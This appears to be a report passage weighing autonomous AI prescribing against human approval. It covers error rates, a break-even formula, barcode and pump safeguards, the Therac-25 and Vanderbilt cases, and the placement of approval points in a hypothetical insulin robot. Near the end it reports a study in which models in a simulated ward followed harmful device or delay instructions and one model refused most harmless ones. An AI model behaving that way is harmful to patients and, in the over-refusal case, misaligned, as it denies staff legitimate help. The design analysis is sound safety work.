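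Studies elsewhere have found similar or higher error rates. *Prevalence and nature of medication administration errors in health care settings* (Keers, Williams and Cooke, 2013) found that staff gave nearly one in five hospital doses incorrectly, mostly at the wrong time. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Yue, 2026) combined 61 studies and estimated that errors occurred in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of doses given to children in hospital. Prescribing error rates in the individual studies ranged from 1.5% to 65.6%.

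Different definitions of an error explain some of this spread. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* reports at least one error in 98.8% of the intravenous doses on three bone marrow transplant wards, and notes that some studies count a late dose or poor sterile technique as an error. But high rates can also include many substantive errors, such as wrong doses. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates in neonatal intensive care units* found errors in 68% of 1,093 observed doses given to newborns. Only one error was a wrong drug, but 219 were wrong doses, or one for every five doses observed.

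Children's doses often depend on weight, which makes them harder to calculate. *AI Tools for Teaching the Safe Administration of Medications in Nursing* (de Oliveira, Ghirotti and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which language models calculated children's doses accurately and took less time than professionals. Models may therefore help most with the tasks that people find hardest.

All of this is a good argument for using models and sets a fair standard for judging them, but it is a weaker argument for letting them act alone. Hospitals have pharmacists check doctors' orders because doctors make mistakes, and nobody takes the 9.0% figure as a reason to stop checking. By the same reasoning, a model that made as many errors as a doctor would need at least the same check.

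A model may need more checking than a doctor with the same error rate, because all copies of it can share a mistake. A model used in 100 hospitals can give the same wrong dose in all of them on the same day, whereas a doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients. If patients on dialysis account for 0.2% of the model's orders, it could get every one of those orders wrong and still be 99.8% accurate on average, so a hospital that looked only at the average could miss the problem.

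A single correction can fix a mistake that every copy of a model makes, whereas a hospital would have to retrain its doctors one by one. But someone has to notice the mistake first. A pharmacist who keeps rejecting the same kind of order is well placed to do so, though the mistake will be fixed only if someone collects the rejections and acts on them.

### The case for letting models act alone

Supporters of autonomy go further and argue that approval can make care worse. The best-known statement of this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic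 disease.

In *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026), Emanuel and his three co-authors set out much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A review of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, compared people, AI and the two together. Combining them improved the results where people were better than AI, but made the results worse than AI alone where AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the worse results: experts tend to override algorithms' advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has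 invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) describe MIRA, an AI agent they built to question simulated patients, order tests and prescribe medicines in a simulated record system. On 311 emergency cases based on real patients, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors. Its prescriptions also did well on checks for allergies, drug interactions and kidney function.

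Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) designed Google's AMIE to manage patients over several visits (*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*). AMIE was also tested on medication knowledge. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) reports that it matched primary care doctors on the easier questions, and Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues report that it did better than them on the harder ones.

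*Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons Toward Artificial Intelligence–Driven Drug Prescription* describes a clinical trial in which an autonomous AI agent prescribed a drug to transplant patients to prevent a severe immune reaction. The agent's developers regard the trial as a proof of concept and want to see whether the approach works in other settings. Both doctors and patients could be receptive to autonomous prescribing.

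Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence for autonomy comes from simulations. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that doing better on a measurable task does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial did not test the AI acting alone, but it shows why a high score for treatment plans is not enough to justify letting a model act without approval.

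A model's average accuracy also hides its worst results. In its main test of 574 cases, MIRA correctly diagnosed 98.6% of patients with appendicitis but only 72.4% of those with pneumonia. When it prescribed, it got the route wrong more often than any other detail. Giving vancomycin by mouth instead of into a vein could kill a patient with a bloodstream infection, even if the rest of the order is right.

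The finding that people worsen the results of a better AI should be taken seriously, but it depends on how we count errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 orders and gets two wrong, one of them a tenfold overdose of insulin. A reviewer stops the overdose, misses the other mistake, and changes five good orders into slightly worse ones. Flawed orders rise from two to six, so accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.4%. Yet the patients are better off, because the reviewer stopped the one error likely to kill somebody. If the five changes were dangerous too, supporters of autonomy would be right that this reviewer made the results worse.

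Waiting for a person can also harm patients. In a 2023 trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Almost six extra weeks on the wrong dose is harmful. But the trial compared the AI with doctors who adjusted the insulin themselves. A doctor who approved the AI's proposals each day might have achieved most of the same gain.

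Some people on both sides would settle this question through licensing. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that supporters want to update prescribing laws to include AI, and that experts such as Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania don't oppose this if AI must meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. This seems reasonable, but pharmacists must still check a licensed doctor's orders.

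In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, insists that doctors have to be in the loop and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. Many people probably wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement would harm fewer patients.

### A break-even test

These arguments pull in different directions because they weigh different quantities, and a simple formula can put them on one scale. Let p be the share of proposals that are still wrong after the automatic checks, and H the average harm of a wrong dose. If nobody reviews the proposals, each one carries an expected harm of p × H. A reviewer with a catch rate of c reduces this to p × (1 − c) × H, so approval prevents p × c × H of harm per proposal. In return, the hospital pays for the review (r) and the patient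 pays for the wait (w). Approval is worth its cost when

p × c × H > r + w

For illustration, suppose that 0.2% of proposals are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of those, each review takes 30 seconds and the wait does no harm. Reviewers then catch, on average, one wrong dose in every 1 ÷ (0.002 × 0.7) ≈ 714 reviews, which take just under six hours. Requiring approval is therefore worthwhile if the average wrong dose does more harm than the loss of six hours of a reviewer's time.

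The result is very sensitive to the model's error rate:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Reviews per error caught | Harm at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71 | 36 minutes of reviewer time |
| 0.2% | 714 | 6 hours |
| 0.02% | 7,143 | 60 hours |

The English estimates give a rough idea of how much harm an average error does. Elliott and colleagues attribute £98.5 million in costs and 1,708 deaths a year to clearly avoidable harm from medicines. If we value each death at £2 million and spread the combined total over 237 million errors, each error does about £15 of harm. By comparison, six hours of a pharmacist's time at £40 an hour costs £240. Even the highest-cost scenario, with £1.6 billion in costs and 22,303 deaths, averages about £195 per error. These averages leave out pain and lasting disability, and the researchers had to estimate the errors and the deaths from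 separate data. Still, they suggest that a hospital with a fairly accurate model would waste a lot of time by having a person approve every proposal for every medicine.

The result changes if a few errors cause most of the harm. If the 4.8 million errors that could do severe harm caused all the harm in the main estimate, the average for those errors would be about £730, three times the break-even point. It therefore makes sense to spend reviewers' time on the medicines and patients for which a mistake could do severe harm.

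The formula assumes that reviewers never wrongly change a correct proposal. We can include the harm that Emanuel and his co-authors worry about by adding a third term, (1 − p) × f × L, where f is the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change and L is the average harm of such a change. If reviewers wrongly change one correct proposal in 200, and each change does harm equivalent to an hour of reviewer time, this term adds the equivalent of 18 seconds of reviewer time to every review and raises the break-even point from 6 hours to about 9.5.

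Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030. According to the formula, if the error rate falls tenfold to 0.02%, approval will stop being worthwhile for any medicine whose average error does harm equivalent to less than 60 hours of reviewer time. That could be most medicines. But to have good evidence of the lower rate, the hospital would need about 15,000 independent cases without an error, by the 3/n rule. A developer may well replace the model before a hospital has collected that many. And if only 30 of those 15,000 ordinary cases involved patients on dialysis, the average would reveal little about the error rate for such patients.

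### A vitamin tablet, insulin and an emergency drug

A doubled dose of vitamin C will usually have no effect. If correcting the error takes a pharmacist ten minutes, the model would have to get more than 7% of these orders wrong before 30-second reviews were worthwhile. A hospital could let the model order the tablets without approval and check a sample of the orders afterwards. In patients on warfarin, however, vitamin K counteracts the drug and may allow a dangerous clot to form. The hospital therefore has to consider each patient's other medicines rather than exempt all vitamins from approval.

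Insulin is a high-alert medicine because too much can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to cause seizures, brain damage or death. Suppose only one wrong dose in 20 has a severe effect, and the harm and treatment together are equivalent to 200 hours of reviewer time. Even if the other 19 do no harm, the average is 10 hours per wrong dose. This is enough to justify requiring approval, even after allowing for the good proposals that reviewers spoil. Delay adds little to the case against approval, since waiting a few minutes for a routine dose rarely matters much. The 200-hour figure is also probably too low if some of these patients die.

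In an emergency, waiting for approval can do more harm than the approval prevents. A patient who needs adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, for example, may stop breathing within minutes. Suppose every wrong dose would be fatal, which is the assumption most favourable to approval. If 0.2% of doses are wrong and the approver catches 70% of them, as before, approval would save 0.14% of patients, or 1.4 in every 1,000. If waiting for the approver raises the risk of death by more than 0.14 percentage points, approval will cause more deaths than it prevents.

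A nurse who is already in the room can approve the dose in seconds, so approval may still be worthwhile. Sending the proposal to a pharmacist in another building would be a bad idea because the pharmacist might be on the phone. If nobody can respond in time, a doctor can authorise a fixed dose in advance for patients who meet written criteria. The system may then act at once, but the model no longer chooses the dose.

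## What deterministic workflows guarantee and how they fail

Giving a fixed dose that a doctor has authorised in advance is a small deterministic workflow. The system might, for example, inject 0.5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh muscle if a patient is an adult, has a suspected allergic reaction and is struggling to breathe. Any member of staff can read this rule and object to it. A tester can also try all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no conditions, only one of which should trigger a dose. If the system gives adrenaline in any of the other seven, the tester can repeat the case, find and correct the faulty line of code, and run all eight again.

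Rules that involve numbers have too many cases to test individually, but testers can concentrate on the boundaries. For a limit of 10 mg an hour, they would enter 10 and values just below and above it. They can skip most other values because they can see from the code that it treats 3 mg and 4 mg alike. Testers can't do this with a language model, because two patients' notes that differ by one word may lead to different doses, and nobody can read the model to find where the boundary lies.

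If the software works as written and the input is correct, a deterministic workflow's output will follow the rule, but the rule may still be wrong for the patient.

### Barcode checks at the bedside

When a nurse scans a patient's wristband, the software opens that patient's list of orders. The nurse then scans the barcode on the package, and the software looks up the drug and strength and compares them with the orders that are due. If everything matches, the nurse gives the dose and the software records it. If the drug, strength or time doesn't match, the software shows an alert.

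The best-known evaluation is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010). Observers at an American teaching hospital watched staff give 14,041 doses, on units with and without barcode scanning and an electronic medication record. Not counting early or late doses as errors, the error rate was 11.5% without the system and 6.8% with it, a relative reduction of 41.4%, and the rate of errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1% to zero, presumably because staff no longer had to copy them.

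This was a before-and-after study without random assignment, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement. The hospital introduced the scanner and the electronic record together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. About one dose in 15 still had an error other than timing.

Newer summaries reach similar but less precise conclusions. According to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, four systematic reviews suggest that scanning may reduce wrong doses, drugs, patients and routes but has little effect on timing. Results varied considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals set up and used their systems differently. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) reports that automated dispensing and scanning together reduced errors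 by 27% to 41%. The upper figure matches the 2010 result, so it may not be independent evidence.

Barcode scanning cannot catch some of the remaining errors. The code identifies a package, but the nurse may still draw up too much of its contents or inject them into the wrong line.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

A smart pump contains a drug library, which the hospital's pharmacists usually write. For each drug, the library lists the permitted concentrations, the dosing unit, and soft and hard dose limits. A nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit after reading a warning, but the pump will not start if the dose is beyond a hard limit.

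Suppose a pump's drug library sets a soft limit of 20 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 40 for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A doctor orders 18 for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The nurse selects heparin and enters the weight and the dose. The pump multiplies them to get 900 units an hour, and runs at 9 ml an hour if the bag contains 100 units per millilitre. If the nurse types 180 instead of 18, the dose is above the hard limit and the pump does not accept it. If the nurse types 28, which is above only the soft limit, the pump shows a warning and the nurse can correct the dose or confirm it.

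Pharmacists can test these limits for every drug in the library before a pump reaches a ward. But the limits apply to heparin in general, so 18 units per kilogram will pass without a warning even if the patient has a bleeding stomach ulcer and should not receive heparin at all.

### Automated insulin delivery

Barcode scanners and pump limits check doses that a person has chosen, but an automated insulin system for people with diabetes sets doses itself, without anyone approving each one. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose about every five minutes. A controller, a program on the pump or a phone, predicts where the glucose level is heading and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. Engineers call this a closed loop because the next reading shows whether the level is moving as predicted.

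The sensor takes a glucose reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a person could not realistically approve every adjustment. The arrangement is acceptable because people approve its limits beforehand. The system gives only insulin, by a single route. A clinician sets the wearer's normal rate and how strongly the controller responds to high glucose. The controller accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses and cuts the flow when it predicts low glucose. If the sensor fails, the pump typically returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm. Most systems also rely on the wearer to announce meals, because insulin acts too slowly for the controller to catch up with a large meal.

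The most important bound is a cap on the rate, because it lets a designer work out the worst case in advance. Suppose the normal rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour and the cap is 3. If the sensor falsely reads high for half an hour, the wearer gets at most 1 unit too many. In someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dl per unit, that could lower a normal level of 120 to a borderline low of 70. Six hours of the same fault would deliver up to 12 extra units, which could kill. Designers therefore also need to limit how long the controller can stay at its maximum rate before the wearer must check the glucose level another way.

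A model that writes hospital orders has no such natural bounds. It can propose any drug by any route, its next order may be unrelated to the last, and a measurement that would reveal a mistake might not arrive for hours. The success of automated insulin delivery is a good argument for autonomy within narrow limits that people can check, but it provides little evidence about whether a model should prescribe freely.

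### Repeating an answer and verifying it

Some developers try to make a language model deterministic by turning off its randomness. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

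Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

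The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. How busy the server is can therefore affect the answer.

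The changes are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and this variation disappeared when the researchers used more precise arithmetic.

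Batching can still change a model's answer to the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a November test in which one prompt gave the same answer when run alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight the answer changed from token 58 onwards. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes such changes to the same cause.

If a model's answers to the same prompt vary because it adds numbers in a different order each time, engineers can prevent this by fixing the order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34%. That slowdown is probably acceptable in a hospital, because staff investigating a wrong medication order can then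 reproduce it exactly.

A repeatable model can still be unsafe. If it writes 10 g of vancomycin for a patient who needs 1 g, it will write 10 g every time it receives the same notes. If a nurse adds a sentence to the notes, the model has a new input, and the old test no longer shows what it will do. Tests on a sample of patients can estimate how often the model is wrong, but they can't rule out a particular dangerous order.

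A system can be safe without being repeatable. Suppose a dispensing cabinet holds the same drug in three drawers and opens one at random. Nobody can predict which drawer will open, but a pharmacist can verify that all three contain the right drug. The useful property is that people can specify acceptable behaviour and check it in advance. They can do this for a pump with a hard limit of 40 units, but not for a language model, even at temperature zero.

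### A wrong rule or a wrong input

A deterministic workflow applies its rules even when they are wrong. If a pharmacist types 400 instead of 40 as the hard limit for heparin, every pump that loads the drug library will accept a tenfold overdose. A flawed AI model copied across many hospitals is dangerous in the same way, but a second pharmacist can find the mistake in the rule by reading one line.

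A good rule can also produce a wrong dose if its input is wrong. The 50 kg patient on heparin weighs about 110 pounds. If a nurse enters 110 as the weight in kilograms, the pump will deliver 1,980 units an hour instead of 900. The screen will still show 18 units per kilogram, which is well under both limits. Testing the limits further wouldn't help, because they work as intended. The hospital needs a separate check on the weight, such as a comparison with the patient's last recorded weight or a scale that sends its reading straight to the record.

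### The Therac-25 and a case nobody foresaw

The most studied failure of medical software involved the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that the machine gave six people massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine had an electron mode for shallow tumours and an X-ray mode for deeper ones. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times higher, because the equipment that shaped the X-rays absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the machine might fire the high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

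*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the March 1986 accident in Tyler, Texas. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed the return key repeatedly to keep the other values. Meanwhile, the software had started to set the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and this part of the program did not register her correction. Another part did and moved the turntable to the electron position. The program did not check that the two settings agreed.

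The screen showed "beam ready", so the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads prescribed. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keys caused a fatal overdose in a second patient.

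People had written every instruction in the program in advance, but the result also depended on how fast the operator typed, which nobody had treated as an input. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until the error message reappeared. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. Faults are much easier to fix when they can be reproduced, but someone first has to find the conditions that cause them.

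AECL had been too confident in the software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. The machines had worked tens of thousands of times before they overdosed anyone, and Leveson gives this as a reason the company mistook reliability for safety. By the 3/n rule, even 30,000 clean treatments would only have shown that overdoses occurred in fewer than about 1 in 10,000, and only if later treatments resembled the earlier ones, which they did not because operators got faster with practice.

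An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug and injured nobody. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses blew whenever new students used it. The students edited the settings in unusual ways that triggered the bug, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL had replaced many such safeguards with software checks in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, because almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions. For a medication robot, the equivalent of the protective circuits would be a dose limit that still works when the main program is wrong.

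### Vanderbilt and the cabinet override

Fixed rules also fail when staff work around them. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* mentions that nurses sometimes stick a copy of a patient's barcode on another object where it is easier to scan. The software then reports a match even if the nurse is with a different patient.

The best-known case of a bypassed check is the death of Charlene Murphey, aged 75, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. While waiting for a scan on 26 December 2017, she asked for something to calm her. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that inspected the hospital, records that the order went in at 2:47 p.m. and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium out of a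 dispensing cabinet instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

*Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes the steps in between. Vaught typed "VE", for the sedative Versed, under the patient's name. Nothing came up because the cabinet was searching by generic name and listed the drug as midazolam. She switched to the override, which gives access to drugs that a pharmacist has not verified for the patient, typed "VE" again and chose the first result. She mixed the powder with liquid, although Versed comes only as a liquid, and missed the words "paralyzing agent" on the vial. After the injection she left for another task. About half an hour later, a transporter found the patient unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died the next day.

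The pharmacist's approval was correct and took two minutes, but it didn't protect the patient, because the cabinet could release a drug the pharmacist had never approved. A barcode scan before the injection would have revealed the mismatch, and ISMP recommends scanning in every area where staff give medicines.

People still disagree about how much the nurse, Vaught, is to blame. Prosecutors argued that she had overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings, according to NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*. Vaught accepted responsibility but testified that technical problems had made overrides routine. She said that this patient's care had involved at least 20 in three days and that nurses needed one even to get a bag of fluids. A jury convicted her in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she received three years'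 supervised probation, according to Becker's. In *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, ECRI objects that the prosecution ignored failures in the system, such as a cabinet that offered a paralysing drug after a user typed two letters.

The cabinet may have been unsafe even if the prosecutors' account of the missed warnings is correct. If nurses need the override to get a bag of fluids, staff can no longer treat its use as a sign that something unusual is happening. But removing the override would endanger patients who need a drug immediately. ISMP therefore recommends restricting overrides to urgent situations, requiring a second person for certain drugs and reviewing overrides daily. Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list.

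ISMP also asked manufacturers to require five letters in a search, because few cabinets hold two drugs whose names begin with the same five. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found at least seven other cases after Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which staff typed three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. But the five-letter rule also caused delays. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. Her patient could wait, but the delay might have been dangerous in an emergency.

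### Comparing the two kinds of system

| | Deterministic workflow | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff can read the rules and test each branch and boundary. | Staff can test a sample of cases and estimate an error rate. |
| Type of failure | It applies a bad rule or a wrong input in the same way every time, and may do something unexpected in a case nobody listed. | It can write a plausible but wrong answer for one patient and a correct one for a similar patient. |
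| Flexibility | It handles only the inputs that its designers planned for. | It can handle free text, misspellings and unusual requests. |
| Repair | Staff correct the rule and rerun the tests. | Developers change the prompt, the data or the model and repeat the whole evaluation, because other answers may change too. |

The Therac-25 shows that a program can be deterministic in principle and still be too complicated for anyone to list its cases. A hospital gets the benefits in the left-hand column only if its rules are simple enough to read and its tests are thorough enough to cover them.

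The model's flexibility also makes it safer in some situations. A language model would probably recognise "Solumedrol" without the hyphen and identify Versed as midazolam. It might also flag a weight of 110 kg as inconsistent with a note describing a small, frail patient, whereas the heparin pump only multiplies the numbers it receives. But a model that usually detects a wrong weight can't replace a hard limit on the dose, so a designer who wants both protections will have to combine them.

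## Placing approval points in a medication robot

A designer can combine a language model with fixed rules. The model reads untidy information and proposes an action, and the rules block any proposal that is certainly wrong. A person must then approve or reject any remaining proposal that could injure someone. Most of the design work is deciding which proposals need approval and what the person needs to see.

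A hypothetical ward robot reads insulin orders, draws up the dose, drives to the bed and injects it. Its first patient this morning is a 74-year-old woman with diabetes. Her doctor has written "5U" on a paper chart, meaning 5 units of rapid-acting insulin with breakfast.

### Listing and grading the actions

The first step is to list everything the robot can do, including things it is not supposed to do. If its arm can reach the buttons of an infusion pump, pressing them belongs on the list, as does waiting. In the simulated ward that Nakao and Takemoto used, models were less likely to refuse instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device than openly destructive instructions.

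The designer then grades each action by how badly an error could hurt the patient, whether staff could reverse it, and how soon they would notice. Staff can treat an insulin overdose with sugar, for example, but only if somebody notices in time, and a drowsy patient may not mention feeling faint. A workable rule is to require approval before any action that could seriously harm the patient and that staff could not reliably reverse in time.

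| Action | Worst likely result of an error | Can staff reverse it? | When would they notice? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the ward with the drawer locked | A late dose | Yes | Within minutes | Fixed rules |
| Draw up the insulin | A wrong dose in the syringe | Yes, by discarding it | When they check the volume | Fixed rules and a volume sensor |
| Inject the insulin | Seizures, brain damage or death | Partly, with sugar | Often after an hour or more | A person's approval |
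| Skip or delay the dose | Dangerously high glucose | Usually, with a later dose | After several hours | An alert to the nurse |
| Record the dose as given | A missed or repeated dose | Yes, until someone acts on the record | Perhaps at the next dose | Sensor data that staff can correct |

The robot therefore needs approval just before the injection, but not for every step. Extra requests interrupt staff and can make them resent the robot. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites a study in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented the same machine, depending on the unit's workload and how often the robot interrupted people.

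### How published schemes would treat the injection

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) sorts tasks by how routine they are and how severe an error would be. It proposes automating routine, low-severity tasks with clear feedback and requiring explicit confirmation for unusual, high-severity ones. For routine tasks where an error would be severe, it suggests automation with an immediate undo or review.

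Volunteers tried three versions of a home pill-support system, using placebos and empty containers. Of the 32 who used all three, 17 preferred automatic logging with an undo button, 12 preferred confirming each entry, and only three preferred full automation. In separate interviews, however, five of 11 older adults chose full automation, some because poor memory or small buttons made repeated confirmation a burden.

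An injection cannot be undone, unlike the log entry that the undo button reversed in this study. Mealtime insulin is routine, since a patient may need it three times a day, but a mistake can cause severe harm. A designer who applied the table literally could let the robot inject first and offer an undo afterwards. You and Zhou's paper does recommend explicit confirmation for dosage changes, but a robot that touches patients also needs a separate check of whether each action can be reversed.

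*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by what they may do. L0 systems explain medical concepts, L1 systems extract and summarise information, L2 systems make recommendations for a particular patient, and L3 systems draft orders and queue them for a clinician to sign. The insulin robot's model would be at L3. The levels help with planning tests because each level inherits the problems of those below it. For example, misreading "5U" is an L1 mistake, but it can put the wrong dose in an L3 order. The levels are less helpful for placing approval points, because drafting an order for vitamin C is also at L3, despite the lower risk.

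A third scheme, *VITAL* (2026), comes from drug development and clinical trials and turns the grades into a score. The injection starts at 7 points, the base score for carrying out a bounded action. Multiplying by 1.5 because it is hard to reverse and by 3 because it directly affects a patient's care gives 31.5, ignoring a further multiplier for poor transparency. Summarising the patient's notes starts at no more than 3 points and reaches 9 at most if staff can easily reverse it. Yet a summary that omits one crucial note could lead to the same injury. *VITAL* sets minimum risk categories to prevent such underestimates, and a hospital that uses any score should do the same.

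### Applying the rules first

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for the checks. Software first blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows everything on a list of harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person. The list of harmless actions reduces "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without thinking.

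In the insulin example, the first mistake never reaches the nurse. A handwritten U can look like a zero, and the model reads "5U" as 50 units. The software blocks the proposal because it exceeds the ward's hard limit of 20 units for a single dose of this insulin.

If a dose is above the limit, the software should send the order back to the doctor and not let the model try again. A model that receives the message "above the limit of 20 units" might propose 20, which would pass.

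The limit also can't catch a smaller misreading, such as "1U" read as 10 units. A second rule could compare the model's number with the source. The phone software in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) replaces the model's figures for frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the drug's name in the scanned text. For an insulin dose, stopping would be safer than substituting a number, because the nearest number may belong to another drug. The comparison would also miss the error if the scanning software turned the U into a zero, since both numbers would then be wrong in the same way. The hospital can avoid this problem by requiring doctors to type the order and spell out "units".

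### Confining the model to proposals

The model should have no means of moving the needle, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough to stop it. Nakao and Takemoto tested prompts with reminders to act responsibly on the 17 models that had most often followed harmful instructions. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

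Limiting the model's permissions is more reliable. Its account might only be able to save a draft, with fixed fields for the patient, drug, dose, unit, route and time. A separate program would control the injector and ignore any draft without a valid approval. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a similar layer of fixed rules for clinical AI. It checks each action that would change something, such as writing an order, and can automatically reduce the system's autonomy. It is a proof of concept, and there is no evidence yet that it makes patients safer.

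The program should also control the order of the steps. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a pharmacy robot that advises customers on emergency contraceptive pills. An earlier version followed a fixed map of the conversation and was too rigid for cases such as a customer who might mention coeliac disease when the drug table lists only "severe malabsorption disorder". The new version uses three language-model agents, which can match the two terms and then use ordinary software to look up the unsuitable pills. A document lists the steps of the conversation, each with a goal, a risk grade from 1 to 5 and a rule for checking that the step succeeded.

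This is a good division of labour, but the researchers relied on the model to follow the document, and it could skip a step when the conversation departed from the plan. They have not yet evaluated the system with customers. In the insulin robot, ordinary code should block the next step until the wristband has been scanned, even if the model's output indicates that the scan succeeded.

### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

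*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an early system of this kind that helps Amazon Pharmacy's technicians turn doctors' directions into clear instructions for patients.

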